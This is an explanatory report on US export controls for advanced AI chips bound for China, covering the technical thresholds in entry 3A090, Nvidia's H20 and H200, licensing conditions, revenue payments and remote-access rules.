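# Export controls on advanced AI chips to China and the national allocation of AI computing power

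## What chip export controls are and why computing power can be rationed

Export controls require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 7, 2022, the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China. An advanced AI chip here means a data-centre processor fast enough to cross a threshold in the regulations; Nvidia's H100 is the standard example. The rules limit how much computing power, or compute, Chinese organisations can own and, since November 2026, how much they can rent abroad. They do not cover most consumer electronics.

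The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods and technology with military uses. The EAR require exporters to get a licence from BIS for particular combinations of item, destination, user and purpose, but seldom forbid a sale outright. BIS decides on applications under a review policy that it publishes in advance. For advanced AI chips going to China, the first policy, set out in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was in most cases a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS was expected to refuse unless the applicant made a case for approval. The requirement still applies after a chip's first sale, so shipping it on to China from a third country or transferring it to a new owner inside China also needs a licence.

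### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model is a neural network, in practice a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets their values. The computer gives the network a piece of data, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, supplies the numbers quickly enough that the processor doesn't sit idle. AI chips developed from graphics processors, which researchers began using for neural networks around 2010 to 2012.

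Since then, developers' use of compute has grown much faster than the chips have improved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and connecting them in larger clusters. They had good reason to do so, because a model's performance on its training task improves smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together, although its skill at any particular job is harder to predict.

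A trained model still needs chips to run. In this process, called inference, the model takes an input, such as a question, and computes an output. A single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, far fewer than its training took, but serving millions of users takes thousands. Sastry and colleagues collected estimates of how much AI computing goes to inference, most of them from before the chatbot boom. Nvidia put the share at 80 to 90 percent and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90 percent, while Google estimated that inference used 60 percent of the energy it spent on machine learning. In a country short of chips, developers can therefore train fewer large models, and companies can serve fewer people with the models they have.

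### Why chips can be counted and withheld

A government could steer AI by acting on any of its inputs, which are data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties.

Large collections of chips are detectable. Amazon, for example, has announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. Eight of these chips in their housing draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. A building with that kind of power supply requires permits, construction crews and a great deal of money, and it is usually visible from above. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are working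 on. A single chip is much harder to detect than a cluster, because a person can carry it by hand.

Chips are also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging the network cable, and while one user occupies it nobody else can have the same computing time. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has downloaded them can copy them for nothing. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are also quantifiable. An inspector can count them, and each has a measurable speed, memory and rate of communication with other chips, so a regulator can set numerical thresholds, whereas there is no comparable measure of a research team's talent.

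The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia designs more than 90 percent of the graphics processors that go into data centres but does not manufacture them itself. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips; in 2020 it held about 90 percent of contract manufacturing at the finest scales, and Samsung, in South Korea, held the rest. To print the circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. The finished chips go largely to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate cloud computing outside China and rent capacity to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. New suppliers cannot appear quickly at most of these stages; ASML's machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

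Sastry and colleagues graded each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on the same four properties:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

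The grades are judgments, and the one for concentration describes a market that can change; the paper itself mentions the 7-nanometre chip that appeared in Huawei's phones in 2023. As the bottom row shows, few organisations can produce a leading model, but once it exists it is hard to detect and measure, and anyone who obtains its weights can copy it.

According to the paper, governments can use this control over compute for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI, for instance through an international chip registry or reports from cloud companies on very large training runs. Allocation means changing who gets compute, and therefore which systems are built, when, and who controls them. Examples include subsidised computing time for universities and a joint project among several countries. Enforcement means using the hardware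 itself to enforce rules, for example by limiting how many chips can be linked together or by blocking a risky training run until several parties agree to it.

Export controls on chips are mainly a rough tool for allocating computing power. Sastry and colleagues write that denying compute to a whole country raises geopolitical tension, strengthens the incentive to build a domestic industry, blocks harmless and useful work along with harmful work, and concentrates power among those who still have access. They call for research into narrower methods. They show that compute can be rationed, but whether a particular ration is wise depends on its purpose.

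### The purposes stated in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly military reasons for its 2022 controls. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make its military planning, logistics and decisions faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS said China was also using them for the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It raised human rights concerns about AI surveillance tools that monitor and track Chinese citizens, and noted China's announced aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same rule restricted chipmaking equipment, because BIS wanted to limit China's ability to make such chips as well as buy them. The BIS announcement, quoted in the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export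 Controls* (2022), referred to "certain high-end chips used in military applications".

The licence requirement covers sales to every buyer in China, although these purposes do not include running a shopping site or a hospital. In its discussion of chipmaking, BIS explained that the Chinese government's policy of military-civil fusion seeks to remove the barriers between civilian research and commerce and the defence industry, which makes it hard for a seller to tell which goods will end up in a weapons programme. Controls that depend on what the seller knows about the customer are therefore much less effective. A control on the item itself avoids this problem, but it also restricts buyers with no military connection.

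This purpose is in some tension with the theory of compute governance. Sastry and colleagues expect limits on compute to work best on very large, general-purpose systems, and say that specialised military AI, for example, may need too little compute to be affected. A cap on chips should hinder large-scale weapons simulation or the training of a leading language model much more than a jamming system that runs on modest hardware. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader aim than BIS did in 2022, citing a long effort to keep Chinese companies from the compute needed for frontier models (the most capable ones) "for military and civilian purposes".

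### Rationing compute and rationing access

In the United States, several authorities each decide part of who gets AI computing power, and no single agency plans the whole. "National allocation" is a name for the combined result. BIS decides which chips may go to which foreign buyers. Government orders and developers' terms of sale determine who may use a particular model. Utilities, grid operators and their regulators determine which data centres get electricity, and how soon. In a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Elly Rostoum lists chip factories, packaging, high-bandwidth memory, power generation and grid connections as bottlenecks, and treats export controls as the part of the system that governs who can have the best hardware. She compares allocating hundreds of thousands of leading chips to negotiating an agreement on military bases. She notes that when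 the US government considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more Nvidia chips a year, officials discussed where the chips would be located, who would operate them and what obligations would come with them. Her commentary is an opinion piece that argues for more building, but its list of bottlenecks is a fair guide to why access to chips alone does not determine who gets computing power, since chips also need a grid connection to run.

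Chinese companies that need a licence to obtain advanced AI chips under US control can still use AI models that run on such chips abroad, as ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that the licence requirement, which dates from November 2023, applies to any entity whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so ByteDance cannot avoid it by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere. Yet ByteDance has generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years, largely as a user of OpenAI's models, according to people familiar with the business cited in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026). It was on course to spend more than a billion dollars a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services.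 Microsoft's Chinese customers reach the models through data centres outside China, for example in Singapore, the Korean outlet Digital Today reported. They can therefore send questions to the models and receive answers without obtaining the chips.

American law allowed this because of what it counts as an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. It likewise saw no export when a company let foreigners use software on an American server, so long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A hosted model, which users reach over the internet while its developer keeps the weights, fits that description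 well. In November 2026 BIS narrowed its position for large amounts of computing power. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim was to stop companies from getting round the chip rules through data centres in third countries.

Where the chip rules don't apply, suppliers' own policies have determined much of Chinese companies' access to American AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic decline to sell to companies in China, while Microsoft sets its own terms and sells OpenAI's models there, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is Microsoft’s biggest AI customer*. OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a summary of the newspaper's investigation in The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies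 as having ties to the Chinese military. Anthropic refuses to supply Chinese companies or the foreign entities they own. The US government has also imposed its own limits on a handful of the most capable models.

Access of this kind is in some respects less useful than owning chips. A company with its own chips can train and run any model it likes, and can continue if relations worsen, while a customer depends on a supplier that can change its terms suddenly. OpenAI, for example, suspended access for users linked to Alibaba after it noticed suspected distillation, the practice of training a rival model on a leading model's outputs. Distillation can also make access more useful than it appears, because a customer may be able to copy some of the model's capability. Conversely, owning chips does not guarantee access to every model. A Chinese company with many lawfully bought chips still may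 not use Anthropic's models, though anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose weights are free to download.

The United States developed its chip export controls over four years, starting with a first rule in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls in October 2023 and added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025 it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries followed on May 31, 2026. In June, Anthropic suspended some models over government restrictions, as KrASIA reported in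 *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. The rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026, and with it BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

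## How the rules define a controlled chip

All of these rules depend on the definition of a chip that needs a licence, which is in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR that describes controlled goods by their technical characteristics. The entry sets numerical limits rather than naming products, and exporters compare those limits with the figures in the manufacturer's manuals and brochures. Nvidia has twice designed chips for China that fell just short of the limits, and BIS responded each time with new limits.

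### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security set two limits in October 2022, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The first was on arithmetic speed. An exporter multiplied the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and the chip reached the limit if the result was 4,800 or more. Bit length matters because chips can work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A processor that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can often perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and either figure gives 4,800.

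The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second on the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, excluding memory chips. This rate is the total across all connections in both directions. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly pass intermediate results to one another. If the links are slow, the processors sit idle part of the time.

These numbers closely match the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links to other Nvidia chips carry 600 gigabytes a second. Its successor, the H100, is about three times as fast, and its links carry 900 gigabytes a second.

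Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the links between chips. The A800, which it announced in November 2022, is an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 of 2023 is an H100 with the same restriction. Both kept their full speed at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Although the H800 scored more than three times the speed limit, it needed no licence under 3A090 because its links were too slow to meet the second condition. That condition also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so Nvidia could not have relied on a setting that customers could reverse. Slower links make training less efficient, but developers can recover part of the loss by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data.

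### TPP and performance density

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had learned of further chips with nearly the same capability for training AI models as the controlled ones. Its October 2023 rule dropped the limit on links altogether, as JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* notes, so slowing them no longer helped. The rule kept the figure of 4,800 but gave the quantity a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a tighter definition:

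> TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations (A × B + C) the chip can do each second, in trillions. The industry counts each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. That is why the formula has a 2, and why 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP.

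The rule uses a chip's speed on ordinary, dense data, but manufacturers' data sheets often give a doubled speed for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100 with sparsity. The rule uses half of that, about 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824.

The second quantity was new:

> Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

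The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package. With these two quantities, BIS divided controlled chips into two groups:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
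| b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Paragraph a covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph b covers weaker ones that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. Under the 2023 rule, a company could send the data-centre chips in paragraph b to China without a licence if it notified BIS in advance and BIS raised no objection within 25 days. The entry excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as most graphics cards for home computers, unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

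BIS added performance density to stop buyers from assembling the power of a restricted chip out of many small ones. If a designer divided an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, but its performance density would still be 19.4, so it would still fall under paragraph a. The designer would have to divide the H100 into ten to get each chip's TPP below 1,600, and the buyer would then need ten packages and many more links to do the work of one H100.

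The next table applies both tests to six Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. It has two dies in one package, and its die area is an estimate.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Meets 2022 test? | Meets 2023 test? |
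|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes (a) |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | No | Yes (a) |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes (a) |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes (a) |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes (a) |

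### The H20 and the limits on memory

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the lower threshold of 2,400, but a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 still falls under paragraph b if its density, which is TPP divided by die area, reaches 3.2. A chip with the H20's TPP therefore needs a die of more than 740 square millimetres to stay below that limit. The H20's die is 814 square millimetres, the same size as the H100's, with much of the circuitry disabled.

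The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. But its memory is faster than the H100's and larger, at 96 gigabytes against 80. That matters for inference because a language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of them to generate each token for a single user. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, enough for roughly 57 tokens a second, while the H100 can manage about 48. Arithmetic speed hardly matters here, because each token takes about 140 billion operations and the H20 can do enough of them for more than 2,000 tokens a second.

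Companies that run models usually serve many users at once, reading each weight once for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. On the same rough figures, the H100 matches the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users and is more than six times as fast with several hundred. Long conversations help the H20, because the chip must also read each user's stored context from memory separately. The H20 was a capable inference chip for some kinds of service, but not a general substitute for the H100. BIS designed the 2023 test with training in mind, so it did not account for this strength.

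BIS closed the gap in April 2025 with an is-informed letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a named export but sets no general rule. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. This restored link speed to the controls eighteen months after BIS had removed it, and made memory bandwidth a reason to restrict a finished chip for the first time. Nvidia's description gave no numerical limits, so the H20's own specifications implicitly set them.

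In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made chips eligible for case-by-case review for sale to China if their total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000 and their "total DRAM bandwidth" is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 as an example. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is one form of it. The bandwidth total covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package, and any memory traffic that the manufacturer has not already counted as link speed. A designer therefore can't get under the bandwidth limit by moving memory elsewhere or giving the connection another name. Applicants must also report link speed, but the rule sets no limit on it for these chips.

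The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had by then also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product. Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, according to the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), so restricting it could slow their production even when the processor was Chinese.

The December 2024 rule added paragraph c to 3A090 to control HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. This density is the bandwidth of a memory stack, or of the package that contains it, divided by its area. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, moves up to 819 gigabytes a second and covers little more than a square centimetre, so its density is about 7. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit, while general consumer memory fell below it. BIS again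 chose a density so that buyers could not get the same bandwidth from a larger number of smaller stacks.

Paragraph c applies only to HBM that has not been packaged with a processor. After packaging, the limits for the finished chip apply instead, so the new rule did not affect the H20. BIS also made an exception for HBM with a density below 3.3 that American or allied companies send to packaging plants in China. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, the memory must go straight to the plant, and the finished chip must generally stay below the 3A090 thresholds. If an outside plant does the packaging, the chips must go back to the memory's exporter, who counts the stacks. If the count is off by more than 1 percent, the exporter cannot ship more memory until it has resolved the discrepancy.

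### Chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs the H100 in California and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan, so a finished chip can go to a customer elsewhere in Asia without ever entering the United States. A control on goods leaving American ports would not cover such a shipment. BIS controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The rule has several versions, each limited to particular combinations of goods, destinations and users. BIS created the advanced computing version in October 2022.

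A chip from Taiwan is subject to the EAR, as if it had come from an American factory, if it meets the limits in 3A090, its designers or manufacturer used American technology, software or equipment that the rule covers, and it is going to a destination that the rule covers. Whoever ships it then needs a licence from BIS. In 2022 the covered destination was China. BIS added other countries of concern in October 2023. The rule later became worldwide, and Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept that scope in November 2026.

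The rules also cover chips designed in China. A Chinese company without access to an advanced factory at home could send its design to a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC, and have the chips shipped back, but the finished chips would need a licence. The 2022 rule also required a licence to send the design itself out of China if a Chinese company had developed it with certain American software.

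A foundry may not know the TPP of a chip it makes for someone else, and the customer can lie about it. In January 2025 BIS therefore introduced a presumption, which it restated in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The foundry must assume that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. An approved or authorised designer can rebut this by certifying the chip's TPP and performance density. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can certify that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

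The transistor count is a stand-in for TPP that a manufacturer can check without trusting its customer. It is the area of the die multiplied by the number of transistors that the production process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres reaches the limit of 30 billion. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors and the H100 about 80 billion, both well above the limit. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The November 2026 rule narrowed how foundries can overcome the presumption for designers who are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

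### What a fixed number can and cannot do

Customs officers and exporters can apply a numerical test to a data sheet without judging what the customer intends to do. But the designer remains free to optimise anything the test does not measure. The 2022 test controlled a chip only if it reached both of two limits, so Nvidia reduced the less valuable quality and kept the other. The 2023 test left out memory bandwidth, and Nvidia built a chip with high memory bandwidth.

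The limits still had an effect. To sell the H20, Nvidia gave up about 85 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed despite using a full-sized die, a much larger concession than it made with the H800. But the limits apply to each chip and do not restrict how many a customer buys, and seven H20s slightly exceed the arithmetic speed of one H100 on paper.

TPP is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. It is a theoretical peak, and real training runs fall short of it by amounts that depend on memory, links and software. Because the formula multiplies speed by bit length, the H100 has the same score at 16 bits and at 8 bits, although a developer who can train with 8-bit numbers gets twice as many operations from the chip. BIS nonetheless applies TPP to whole data centres in its November 2026 rule, which sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, equal to about 760 H100s.

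A fixed threshold becomes stricter relative to the best available chips as technology improves. In 2022 the limit of 4,800 was just below the A100's score, and the newer B200 scores more than seven times the limit. A widening gap between uncontrolled chips and the best ones may suit a government that wants to hold a rival back, but the same threshold gradually covers ordinary products too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this as its reason for exempting slower chips outside data centres. The foundry rule addresses the problem by raising its transistor limit on a timetable, but BIS has not done the same for the TPP limit.

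The January 2026 ceiling is also based on existing products. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, rates its MI325X at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900, just under the 21,000 allowed. BIS named the MI325X and the H200 as examples of eligible chips. The ceiling will need another decision when manufacturers stop making these chips.

Each revision is costly for companies because they plan chips years ahead. After the April 2025 letter, Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. Companies commenting on the 2022 rule had already asked for more consultation and longer notice. Some complained that only a handful of specialists could understand the rule, and that cautious firms would refuse lawful sales. They also found more than one way to calculate the speed figure. BIS rejected the complaint about specialists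 but agreed that the calculation needed a clearer definition, so it introduced the TPP formula.

BIS had a strong argument against longer notice. It replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile components for supercomputers. The same holds for any chip limit that BIS announces in advance, because buyers can order the affected products before they need a licence.

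## Licences for sales to China: refusal, quotas and payments

A chip above the thresholds can still go to China if BIS grants a licence. BIS refers applications to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, a committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides, and a department that loses can appeal to more senior committees and finally to the president. All of these reviewers start from the published review policy. The presumption of denial that applied from October 2022 gave companies little reason to apply. When BIS relaxed the policy for some chips in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

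Since April 2025 the president and his cabinet have made the largest decisions themselves, often in the middle of trade talks with Beijing.

### The H20 and the 15 percent share

The US government told Nvidia on April 9, 2025 that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected, because it could reuse some of the materials. Few customers outside China wanted the H20, since its main advantage was that it could legally be sold there, although one later bought about $650 million worth.

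The block lasted three months. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences.

In August it became public that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales in China of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected the money but had not published a regulation requiring it. There was little revenue to share, since Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July, and its H20 sales in the following quarter were about $50 million.

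Lawyers raised two objections to the arrangement. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, forbids the government from charging a fee for the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The Constitution also provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The statutory objection looks stronger for the H20, because a chip shipped directly from the factory in Taiwan to China is arguably not exported from any American state. The government could answer that the companies volunteered a share of later revenue, not a fee for processing their applications, but a company that cannot sell without a licence is in a weak position to refuse. A court would also need someone with standing to sue, and the companies that pay have the least reason to do so because they would risk their own licences.

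Licence payments also face a policy objection. A payment doesn't remove a sale's danger to national security, and a harmless sale shouldn't have needed a licence. Many sales may fall between these extremes, and perhaps the public should get something in return for a modest risk, but a government that earns money from approvals has a reason to approve more of them.

### First refusal for American buyers

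While the White House was negotiating over revenue, the Senate was considering the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, which would have given American customers priority. A company that wanted to sell advanced chips to China or another country of concern would have had to certify that it had offered them to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and was not giving the foreign buyer better terms. BIS could not have granted a licence without this certification.

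The bill's right of first refusal would have been close to a ban when American companies wanted more chips than Nvidia could make, because there would always have been another American order to fill, but it would have had little effect on Nvidia when chips were plentiful. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business supported the bill, and also stood to gain from it because they were among the largest buyers.

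The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. The White House opposed it, and negotiators from the two chambers left it out of the final text, published on December 7. The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 percent. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes his statement that the policy would "support American jobs".

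The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20. It has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, and its TPP of 15,824 is nearly seven times the H20's.

### The conditions of the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. An application is reviewed case by case only if the exporter certifies that a list of conditions is met, or commits to supplying that certification before export. Meeting all the conditions does not entitle the exporter to a licence. Applications with neither the certification nor the commitment are still subject to the presumption of denial.

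The chip must first be under the rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. The H200 is well below both, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second against a limit of 6,500. The applicant must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.

To qualify, chips must also be exported from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Shipments from a third country and transfers within China remain under a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The same presumption applies to sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Alibaba might therefore get a licence for a data centre in Beijing, but would probably be refused one for the same chips in Malaysia.

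BIS also set a quota. Under the binding text, the total TPP of a given chip exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total TPP of that chip shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from the chip's first American shipment to the date of the application. The introduction to the rule instead describes the quota as half of the product shipped to American customers. For the H200 the two measures give the same result, because every H200 has the same TPP.

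Suppose Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers when it first applies, and 1.2 million when it applies again after exporting 400,000 to China. These sales figures are invented for the example:

| | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
| H200s shipped in the United States to date | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Their total TPP | 15.8 billion | 19.0 billion |
| Cap for China and Macau (50 percent) | 7.9 billion | 9.5 billion |
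| Cap in H200s | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Already exported to China and Macau | 0 | 400,000 |
| Still available | 500,000 | 200,000 |

Because the count is cumulative, the cap never falls. It stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips, but Nvidia can still use what remains. Each model has its own cap, so a second eligible chip adds to the total that China may buy. A new chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales and therefore a cap of zero, if the rule is read literally. The H200 cap depends only on American sales of H200s, although American customers also buy Blackwell chips. The 500,000 H200s in the example have about the same total TPP as 220,000 B200s.

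The next condition resembles the GAIN AI Act, but unlike the bill, it does not require the exporter to offer the chips to American buyers first. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, and will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This is hard to prove or disprove, because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, and a production slot used for one could often have gone to the other. The condition does not mention high-bandwidth memory, which both also need. BIS relies on the exporter's certification and supporting data, which it says it will routinely check.

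Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more capable than described in the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a sample that it picks from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use a disqualified laboratory lose case-by-case review until they find another.

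The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, nor for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no party to the sale is on BIS's Entity List, its register of restricted organisations. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The licence also covers models trained on the chips. The buyer may not pass their weights to anyone the application did not name unless BIS agrees, although BIS has few ways to detect copying inside a Chinese data centre.

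The 25 percent charge is a tariff and is not part of the BIS rule. The government collects it on chips imported into the United States before they go on to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains. Chips made in Taiwan would not normally need to pass through the United States, but the licence conditions require it because only exports from the United States qualify and the laboratory must test the chips there. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the BIS rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

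A tariff on chips that pass through the United States is easier to defend in court than the 15 percent share. Congress has authorised presidents to impose tariffs on national security grounds, and the constitutional ban covers only taxes on exports. Critics can still argue that a charge on goods that enter the country only to leave it again is in effect an export tax. Routing the chips through the United States may even strengthen that argument, because they are then exported from an American state, unlike an H20 sent directly from Taiwan.

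### Approved, stored and delivered

In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential BIS licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the number requested. Some applications for the rest may have been pending or withdrawn rather than refused.

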